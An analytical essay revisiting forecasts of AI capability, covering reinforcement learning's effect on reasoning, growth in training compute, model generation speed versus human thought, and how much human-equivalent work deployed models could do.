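A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem will sometimes guess the answer, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. By that standard, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts.

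Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. Those problems were relatively easy, and the researchers checked only a handful from the harder AIME. But base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is almost impossible.

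Newer evidence suggests the answer depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On the 2024 AIME, training raised the score for a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests.

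They also compared the strategies the model used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that the base model had not used in any of its 16 answers. In one programming problem about finding patterns in a text, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

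Sixteen answers are too few to establish that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a given number of attempts. A model could therefore solve a wider range of problems after training without having learned any new strategies.

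In chess, Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability the model gave to every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Even before training, a move with a 5 per cent probability would appear at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time. So here, too, training was closer to making the model choose a move it had neglected than to teaching it a new one.

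For a projection of cost, it may not matter much whether reinforcement learning creates a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. It needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, and a reliable way to recognise the right answer. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50 per cent, one attempt gives the same chance, which saves 68 attempts on every later use. Training therefore reduces the computation per task in this case, although it has the opposite effect when it encourages longer chains of thought.

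### Has progress slowed since October 2025?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Ord expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one only from 2027. He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and could then afford another tenfold increase.

So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index of many tests rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rate over the previous two years at 14 points a year. The faster progress that came with reasoning models has continued for almost a year since Ord's essays, but it is too early to test his forecast of an appreciable slowdown.

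Ord argued that further gains would require ever more inference, and these measures may also miss that problem. When a test leaves out cost, such gains look like ordinary progress, which is partly why he expected METR's time horizons to keep growing.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers limited evidence, based on four measures up to the spring of 2026. Progress had accelerated on three of them, where the data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models that started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This pattern would fit the idea that much of the acceleration came from giving models more room to work. But other explanations are possible, because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like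 WeirdML, and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

However, some changes since Sonnet 3.7 show that training can still make each token more useful. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much more concise in Sonnet 4, and models have become better at problems they must solve in a single forward pass, without writing any reasoning down. Epoch AI doesn't think reinforcement learning caused the single-pass improvement, so part of the gain came from pretraining or from other changes that Ord's two slopes don't measure.

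Measuring the split properly would require several copies of one base model, each trained with a different amount of reinforcement learning and tested at a range of token budgets. Ord thinks someone inside a leading company could do this easily. Outsiders usually have only the finished models, and don't know which base the developer used or how much reinforcement learning it added. If they compare one release with the next, they attribute the effects of everything else that changed to reinforcement learning. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning, more inference and long chains of thought within the same few months, which makes the effects harder to separate.

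## Did training compute keep growing as projected?

Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million human-speed years assumes a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. Reaching that from GPT-3 in ten years would require training compute to grow about 2.8 times each year. Compute for the largest known training runs has grown faster than that, but compute for most of the best models has grown more slowly. Since September 2024, developers have also moved more of their training into reinforcement learning, which uses computation differently from pretraining.

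### The largest models and the best ones

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so most figures are outside estimates. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, compiled around mid-2025, except the one for Grok 4, which is from a later Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Training, FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
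| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| Steinhardt's GPT2030 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 480 |

Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. For GPT-4 and Grok 3, Epoch AI worked from the chips and the length of the training run. Its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet relies on Anthropic's comments about cost and could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. For several other models, it estimated compute from test scores, using the relation between the two in models where it knew both. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known training compute. Epoch AI didn't try the method on reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on how much computation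 they use to answer, so the list has no figure for either.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used a twentieth of Steinhardt's figure of 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would reach that figure 1.9 years after Grok 4's release, around May 2027. Growth of four to six times a year would put the date between March and September 2027. Compute would have to less than double each year for the largest run to reach 10²⁸ FLOP only in 2030.

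If fivefold growth continued until mid-2030, the largest run would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but there may not be enough electricity for that. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a single data-centre campus with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power could support between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that a network of sites across the United States could support up to 2 × 10³⁰. Steinhardt's figure is at the bottom of the range for a single campus.

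The fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most computation, which are not always the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of less than 1.6 times a year, and at that rate training compute would not reach 10²⁸ FLOP until about 2037. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt had already set aside a forecast of the largest model's size in 2030 because the largest model might not be the best.

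Epoch AI appears to have published no estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, and in September its summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses from the hardware available to developers that pretraining for the largest 2026 models takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These models probably include Anthropic's Mythos 5. He expects the figure to reach 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028. The 2026 figure is a little over half of what the fivefold trend gives for the middle of that year, but it excludes reinforcement learning. An equal amount of compute for reinforcement learning would bring the total back to the trend.

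### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

Training compute grew a hundredfold from each whole-numbered GPT model to the next. With GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, OpenAI tried to take half a step, a tenfold increase. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. OpenAI also charged ten times as much per output token as for GPT-4o, which suggests that the model was very large.

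Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's. Ten times GPT-4's would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI apparently inferred its figure from GPT-4.5's test scores, assuming that models trained with more compute score higher. If GPT-4.5 scored poorly for the compute used to train it, the estimate would be too low.

OpenAI seems to have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes the company thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of what a tenfold increase over GPT-4 would have required.

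GPT-5 followed in August 2025. On the old pattern it would have taken more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Part of the explanation is that the methods used for reasoning models get more out of post-training, which is all the training that comes after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

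OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much computation as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training at a new scale takes a large supply of good training problems and many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. The lower cost of running a small model may have mattered too, though OpenAI could have made one by distilling a large model, which means training a small model to imitate it. This account is an outsider's reconstruction of OpenAI's decisions.

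GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Davidson's "effective compute" can account for this because it counts better methods as extra computation. If the new methods are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, GPT-5 has more effective compute as long as it used more than a tenth of GPT-4.5's training compute. But forecasters could estimate that factor only once they had reasoning models to test. This is less of a problem for Steinhardt, who predicted skills mostly from trends in test scores and used training compute mainly to estimate how much work the model could do.

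### How much of training is now reinforcement learning?

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 appeared to show that the company's post-training compute had matched its pretraining compute by July 2025.

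The chart is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's totals, though. If Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3 and an equal amount of reinforcement learning, it would have used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI lists. xAI may have been comparing chip time instead of FLOP. Reinforcement learning does fewer FLOP in the same chip time than pretraining, because the model writes its attempts one token at a time.

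*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At the middle of each range, reinforcement learning would use between a seventh and two-fifths as many FLOP as pretraining in the same chip time. Grok 4's total would then be 5.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, much closer to Epoch AI's figure. However, these rates are assumptions about a different chip, and Grok 4 may not have started from Grok 3's pretraining. Ord later assumed that developers were still well short of parity between reinforcement learning and pretraining, which also suggests that Grok 4 may not have been typical.

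Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. Generating an attempt takes 2N FLOP per token and training on it takes another 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every attempt. That share rises when the developer discards attempts. In Steinhardt's example of training on five of every 32 chains of thought, generation accounts for 76 per cent of the computation. Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP because chips are less efficient at it. If they are a fifth as efficient when generating attempts as when training on them, generation takes more than 60 per cent of the time even when the developer discards nothing.

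Longer chains of thought increase the compute needed to train a model as well as to run it. A model that writes ten times as many tokens per attempt takes about ten times as much compute to train on the same number of attempts.

### Experiments, training runs and users

The final training run is a small part of the computation that goes into a model. Developers also run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of this. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

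The Chinese companies' spending figures come from stock-market filings, and the cost of each final run is estimated from its FLOP, the efficiency of the chips and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The results are uncertain. One video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and leaving out that model's family lowers the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending to 12.2 per cent. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

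Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear how much of the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

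According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between running models for users and research and development (R&D), after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, they used only about 5 per cent of the company's total.

Anthropic spends more on training and research than on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which draws on press reports, put its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), the company's prospectus gives a slightly higher total of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, three times the 2024 figure. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its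 compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of an $8.95 billion bill, down from as much as 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, even though customers wanted more compute than the company had.

Developers will soon have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would take about 220 days to perform 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects roughly another fourfold increase in 2026. Half of OpenAI's chips could then complete the run in under four months.

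### Did pretraining stall or pause?

Some people took GPT-5's smaller training run as a sign that adding more pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5's disappointing results support this view, as does Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that didn't clearly outperform other companies' best models.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested the idea with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Because Meta's methods changed little in that time, differences in the models' scores should mainly reflect differences in pretraining compute. tmychow then extrapolated from GPT-4 along the same slope, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted or better. But OpenAI's methods had probably improved between the two models,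 and if some of the gain came from those improvements, the extra compute contributed less than the trend suggests.

Cost is a better reason to think that growth in pretraining compute only paused. Epoch AI estimates that once reasoning methods were available, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In its example, tripling post-training compute costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for pretraining. A developer would therefore choose to scale post-training even if scaling pretraining still worked as well as before.

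That advantage disappears as post-training becomes a large part of the budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that a shortage of good text or of problems for reinforcement learning could prevent this. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't check the prediction without an estimate of its training compute.

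The evidence up to 2025 fits a pause better than a stall, but growth could still slow later. Nesov thinks that developers have enough text to train the largest models of 2026, but that the largest models of 2028 would need 4.5 times as much text as developers have. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

Money could also become a limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they continue to quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will be using about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. To keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion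 in 2027. Unless growth slows much sooner, the largest training runs will pass 10²⁸ FLOP before money becomes a limit.

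## Do reasoning models still work faster than people?

Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to think five times as fast as a person, and OpenAI's best models already write at about that rate. But reasoning models use many more tokens per task than earlier models, so a model can write faster than GPT-4 and still take longer to finish the same task.

### Writing speed and working speed

A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes 6,000 a minute, 12 times Steinhardt's figure of 500 for human thought. If a model without long reasoning answers a question in 500 tokens, it takes five seconds, while a person thinking the same number of tokens takes one minute. Suppose a reasoning model uses 30 times as many tokens, roughly the ratio Ord found for Sonnet 3.7's longest reasoning on hard mathematics problems. At the same speed, its 15,000 tokens take two and a half minutes, so it answers at 0.4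 times the person's speed instead of 12 times.

This doesn't show that the person would finish first, because the example assumes the person thinks only as many tokens as the short answer contains. Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute is a rate of thought, and most of the reasoning model's 15,000 tokens are thought too. If the question is hard enough to take a person half an hour, the person also gets through 15,000 tokens, and the model is still 12 times as fast. In general:

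person's time / model's time = (model's tokens per minute / 500) × (person's tokens / model's tokens)

A model that generates 100 tokens a second finishes before a person unless it uses more than 12 times as many tokens. But nobody can count the tokens a person uses to think, so timing people and models on the same work is a better comparison.

### How fast do current models write?

A few years ago, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, 10 tokens a second was fast enough for a chatbot, because people read at about that speed. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a company that tests AI models, put the model at 45 to 49 tokens a second. That is 5.4 to 5.9 times the human rate of thought, taken as about 8.3 tokens a second, and slightly above Steinhardt's forecast for 2030. Measurements vary, and a Korean edition of the page, *GPT-6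 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, gives 71 tokens a second. If people's thoughts count as full sentences, the human rate is about 93 tokens a second, and Astra is slower than a person at either measured speed.

Other models write much faster. The June figures in the table come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis' measurements. The Llama figure comes from a 2025 essay, *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*.

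| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 45–49 | 5.4–5.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | June 2026 | 212 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | June 2026 | 222 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2026 | 358 | 43 |
| Mercury 2 | June 2026 | 1,075 | 129 |
| Llama 70B on Cerebras chips | 2025 | 1,500 | 180 |

The last two already exceed the 125 times human speed that Steinhardt thought a developer could reach by giving up some output. However, neither is a leading model. Llama 70B is an older open model running on specialised chips, and Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and refines them instead of writing them in order. Mercury 2's speed is also uncertain. Its developer, Inception, claimed 1,009 tokens a second at its launch in February 2026, but AI := Driven (2026) reported an independent figure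 of about 655.

OpenAI now also sells extra speed for its best models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). An "Ultrafast" mode generates up to 4.5 times as many tokens a second as standard mode but uses up a subscriber's quota faster, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. If the standard rate matches GPT-6 Astra's, Ultrafast would reach about 200 to 220 tokens a second, or roughly 25 times the human rate.

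None of these rates is enough to predict how long a task will take. The next table gives Artificial Analysis' results for GPT-6 Astra at each effort setting on an index of tests in knowledge work, coding and science.

| Effort | Index score | Tokens per second | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
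| Medium | 52 | 46 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 48 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

From the lowest setting to the highest, the model generates tokens only 8 per cent more slowly, but it writes five times as many, so each task takes six times as long. Going from the high setting to the maximum more than doubles the time per task and raises the score by two points.

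### Timing people and models on the same work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, presents 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. A skilled person needs a median of about 96 minutes of active work per task. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model takes about 40 minutes per task and scores 72.6 per cent, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes and scores 65.7 per cent.

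On these figures, Astra finishes tasks 2.4 times as fast as a person, which is less than half its advantage in tokens per minute. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's times come from its own simulations and the human figure is a median. The tasks also involve a lot of clicking and waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, and a model has to read the result of one action before choosing the next.

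A fast attempt also saves little time if it fails. Suppose a person can tell at once whether the model has succeeded, and does the whole task again if it hasn't. With a success rate p, the average time is:

40 + (1 − p) × 96 minutes

Using Astra is faster on average than doing the work by hand, which takes 96 minutes, only if Astra finishes more than 42 per cent of the tasks. If it finishes 72.6 per cent, the average time is 66 minutes, which is about 1.4 times as fast as working by hand. Sol takes so long that it would need to finish 78 per cent of the tasks to match the time by hand. It finishes fewer than that, so using it would be slower.

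Even that may be too favourable to Astra, because a score on this benchmark can include credit for unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model it tested, earned 54.8 per cent with partial credit but finished only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 used less than a fifth as many tokens and levelled off near 13 per cent. On the longest tasks, completion fell towards zero even where partial scores stayed high. The agents lost track of instructions, skipped checks, and used less than 7 per cent of their budget on finding and fixing their own mistakes. If 72.6 per cent is a partial score, Astra's real success rate could be below the 42 per cent it needs to save time.

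Better training can help a model finish sooner without generating tokens faster. OpenAI reports that Astra takes 47 per cent less time than Sol on these tasks, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### Why more chips don't buy much more speed

Steinhardt's rule was that an operator could make a model k² times faster by cutting total output by a factor of k. If that held, an operator could make up for reasoning chains 25 times as long by cutting total output to a fifth.

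A model has to write the tokens in a chain one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can therefore speed up a single chain only by shortening each forward pass. The chips split each layer's work and then combine their results, so they have to wait for one another at every layer. Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* mentions a delay of a few microseconds per layer but leaves it out of the rule.

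Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the full paper behind Epoch AI's summary, put the delay back. In the simplest version of his model, a dense model with L layers runs on n chips:

time per token ≈ L × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + parameters in bytes / (n × memory bandwidth)

The first term is the time the chips take to exchange results, which they do four times per layer. It grows with the number of chips because more of them take part in each exchange. The second is the time they take to read the parameters from memory, which shrinks with more chips because each reads a smaller share. Past some number of chips, adding another increases the exchange time more than it reduces the reading time, so the model runs slower.

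GPT-3 runs fastest on 42 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It has 96 layers and 350 gigabytes of parameters, at two bytes each, and each chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second. With 42 chips, reading the parameters takes 2.5 milliseconds per token and the exchanges between chips take 4.2, so the model produces a token every 6.7 milliseconds, or 148 a second. Under Steinhardt's rule, doubling k means spreading the model over four times as many chips, which should make it four times as fast, at nearly 600 tokens a second. But with 170 chips, reading takes 0.6 milliseconds and the exchanges take 9.2, which lowers the speed to about 100 tokens a second.

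Erdil's full model adds a fixed delay of 10.8 microseconds to every exchange, 6.8 to start the exchange and 4 to start the calculation that goes with it. Chinchilla's 80 layers require 320 exchanges per forward pass, so the delays alone would take about 3.5 milliseconds. Steinhardt had estimated 0.7 milliseconds for the whole pass. If each pass produced one token, the delays would limit Chinchilla to about 290 tokens a second, or 35 times human speed.

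Reaching 125 times human speed would take about 1,040 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 was the fastest of the five large language models that Erdil studied with the full theoretical model, at 215 tokens a second, or 26 times human speed. Erdil's speeds are theoretical maximums on H100 chips and assume the operator doesn't care about cost.

The simple model also implies that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its size. Starting from 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this rule gives 135 for the 70-billion version and 56 for the 405-billion one, and both match what the leading providers achieved on Nvidia chips. The rule also roughly fits McKinney's tests of the Pythia models. Steinhardt's budget of 10²⁸ FLOP would suit a dense model with about 9 trillion parameters. If the rule holds at that size, the model would generate only about 12 tokens a second on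 H100s, 1.4 times the human rate.

New chips would increase speed only gradually. Erdil found that each generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by about 25 per cent at the same cost per token, so it would take five or six generations to get from 12 tokens a second to Steinhardt's figure of five times human speed. Developers have reached that speed sooner partly by using models with far fewer active parameters.

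### Why long chains make it worse

To relate a new token to earlier ones, a model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token already in its context. The chips store these numbers in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them each time. They have to read the entire cache for every new token.

A chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but it must read a separate KV cache for each user because their contexts differ. Adding users to the batch therefore doesn't make reading the caches more efficient. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, whose cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache per user for each new token, compared with 244 gigabytes of parameters for the whole batch. With more than about seven users in a batch,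 the caches take longer to read than the parameters do.

If the context starts empty, the cache averages half its final size over a chain of reasoning, so the total amount of cache read grows with the square of the chain's length. Mistral Large 2 would read about 0.18 terabytes of cache to write 1,000 tokens and about 160 terabytes to write 30,000, which is roughly 900 times as much reading for a chain 30 times as long.

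Developers can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 uses. The compression requires more arithmetic, which can become the bottleneck at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

### Drafting ahead and working in parallel

Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost speed. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in one forward pass because the draft already contains them. The chance that it keeps a token depends on the probabilities both models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it chooses a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. Erdil explains that the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so there is no loss of quality.

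If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, and the small one drafts γ tokens at a time, Erdil's estimate of the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and drafts of five tokens, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting adds half the time of a pass, and generation becomes about 2.2 times as fast. Erdil's full model gives similar speedups at a fixed cost: 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for the 405-billion-parameter version. *Speculation Parallelism for Provably Faster Lossless Language Model Inference* cites speedups of up to four times, but only when the small model is fast and accurate enough. Each draft must still follow the one before it, so a chain 30 times as long takes about 30 times as long to write.

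Running attempts in parallel can save more time, but it uses more computation. Suppose a model succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts at a programming problem, and each attempt takes two minutes. Trying one after another would take 40 minutes on average. Running 50 at once gives a 92 per cent chance of a correct program after two minutes, provided a test can identify it. Parallel attempts don't help when one step depends on the result of the last. On the AIME, 64 short attempts by GPT-4o did far worse than one long attempt by o1.

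*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that generation is still far from any physical limit. Developers could build chips around a particular model, shorten its chains of thought, or train it to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The essay estimates that all these improvements together could cut the time to write a program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. This estimate is speculative, but the Cerebras result shows that Erdil's limits apply to Nvidia's H100s and not to every chip. Faster memory alone achieves less. Chips from the company Groq read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, but Erdil found they generated tokens only two to three times as fast.

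### Which tasks can models still do faster?

Models have the largest advantage on work that involves a lot of reading. They process a document's tokens in parallel because the text already exists. A person reading 300 words a minute would need more than four hours to read a document of 100,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B would need about 3.5 seconds for the arithmetic involving its parameters on eight H100s running at half their peak speed, plus additional time for attention.

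Reasoning models are also faster than people at long pieces of writing that need little planning. A person dictating at 160 words a minute produces about 213 tokens a minute, while Astra writes 2,700 at its slowest setting.

On hard problems, a model's speed advantage depends on how much longer its reasoning is than a person's. The AIME allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. Astra could write 32,000 tokens in 12 minutes, so it would finish within the time limit on any question that needs fewer. At its maximum setting, Astra averages more than three minutes before it begins to answer, so it could easily be slower than a person on a question that the person can answer in a minute.

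Faster thinking also saves little time on work that is mostly waiting. If a programmer spends an hour thinking and another hour waiting for tests to run, a model that does the thinking 5.4 times as fast would finish in 71 minutes instead of 120. If the thinking took no time at all, the job would still take an hour because of the tests.

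## How many copies can be run, and how much work can they do?

Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million human-speed years for GPT2030 is an amount of text, with each year counted as 263 million tokens. To convert that text into work, one also has to know how many tokens a model uses to do what a person does in an hour. Reasoning models have made this number variable, so the calculation needs a separate term for it.

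### Capacity with the new variable

Suppose a group of chips can generate S tokens a second, and a model uses h tokens to do an hour of human work. The chips generate 3,600 × S tokens in an hour, so they do as much as this many people working at the same time:

workers = 3,600 × S / h

At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, an hour of human work takes 30,000 tokens, and each AI worker uses 8.3 tokens a second. If longer reasoning raises the tokens needed for the same hour of work to 300,000, the same chips do a tenth as much work.

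The training overhang can be rewritten in the same way. If training took C FLOP and the model has N active parameters:

hours of human work = C / (2N × h)

Almost every term has changed since 2023. Developers use more training computation, part of which now goes to reinforcement learning and doesn't make the model larger. Mixture-of-experts designs have kept N small, and newer chips generate more tokens a second. These changes all raise capacity. Longer reasoning lowers it by raising h, and agents' long inputs lower it by reducing S.

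The value of h is hard to estimate. The 30-fold increase in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output on difficult mathematics doesn't measure it directly, because people also think for longer about hard problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough estimate for longer work. A person needs a median of 96 minutes per task and Astra about 40. If Astra wrote 45 to 49 tokens a second for the whole 40 minutes, it would use about 70,000 tokens for each hour of human work, or 2.4 times Steinhardt's figure. Astra succeeded in 72.6 per cent of attempts, and counting the failures as worthless raises the estimate to about 97,000 tokens.

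Astra spends some of its 40 minutes waiting for programs to respond, so it probably writes less than this. But its true success rate may be lower than its score. Multiples of 10 and 30 therefore best fit heavy reasoning, and the multiple for routine computer work may be closer to 3.

### The overhang of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developer published both numbers needed, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. By the 3D rule, its overhang is 44.4 trillion tokens, or about 170,000 human-speed years.

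| Tokens per hour of human work | Years of work, day and night | Years of full-time employment |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 170,000 | 740,000 |
| 300,000 | 17,000 | 74,000 |
| 900,000 | 5,600 | 25,000 |

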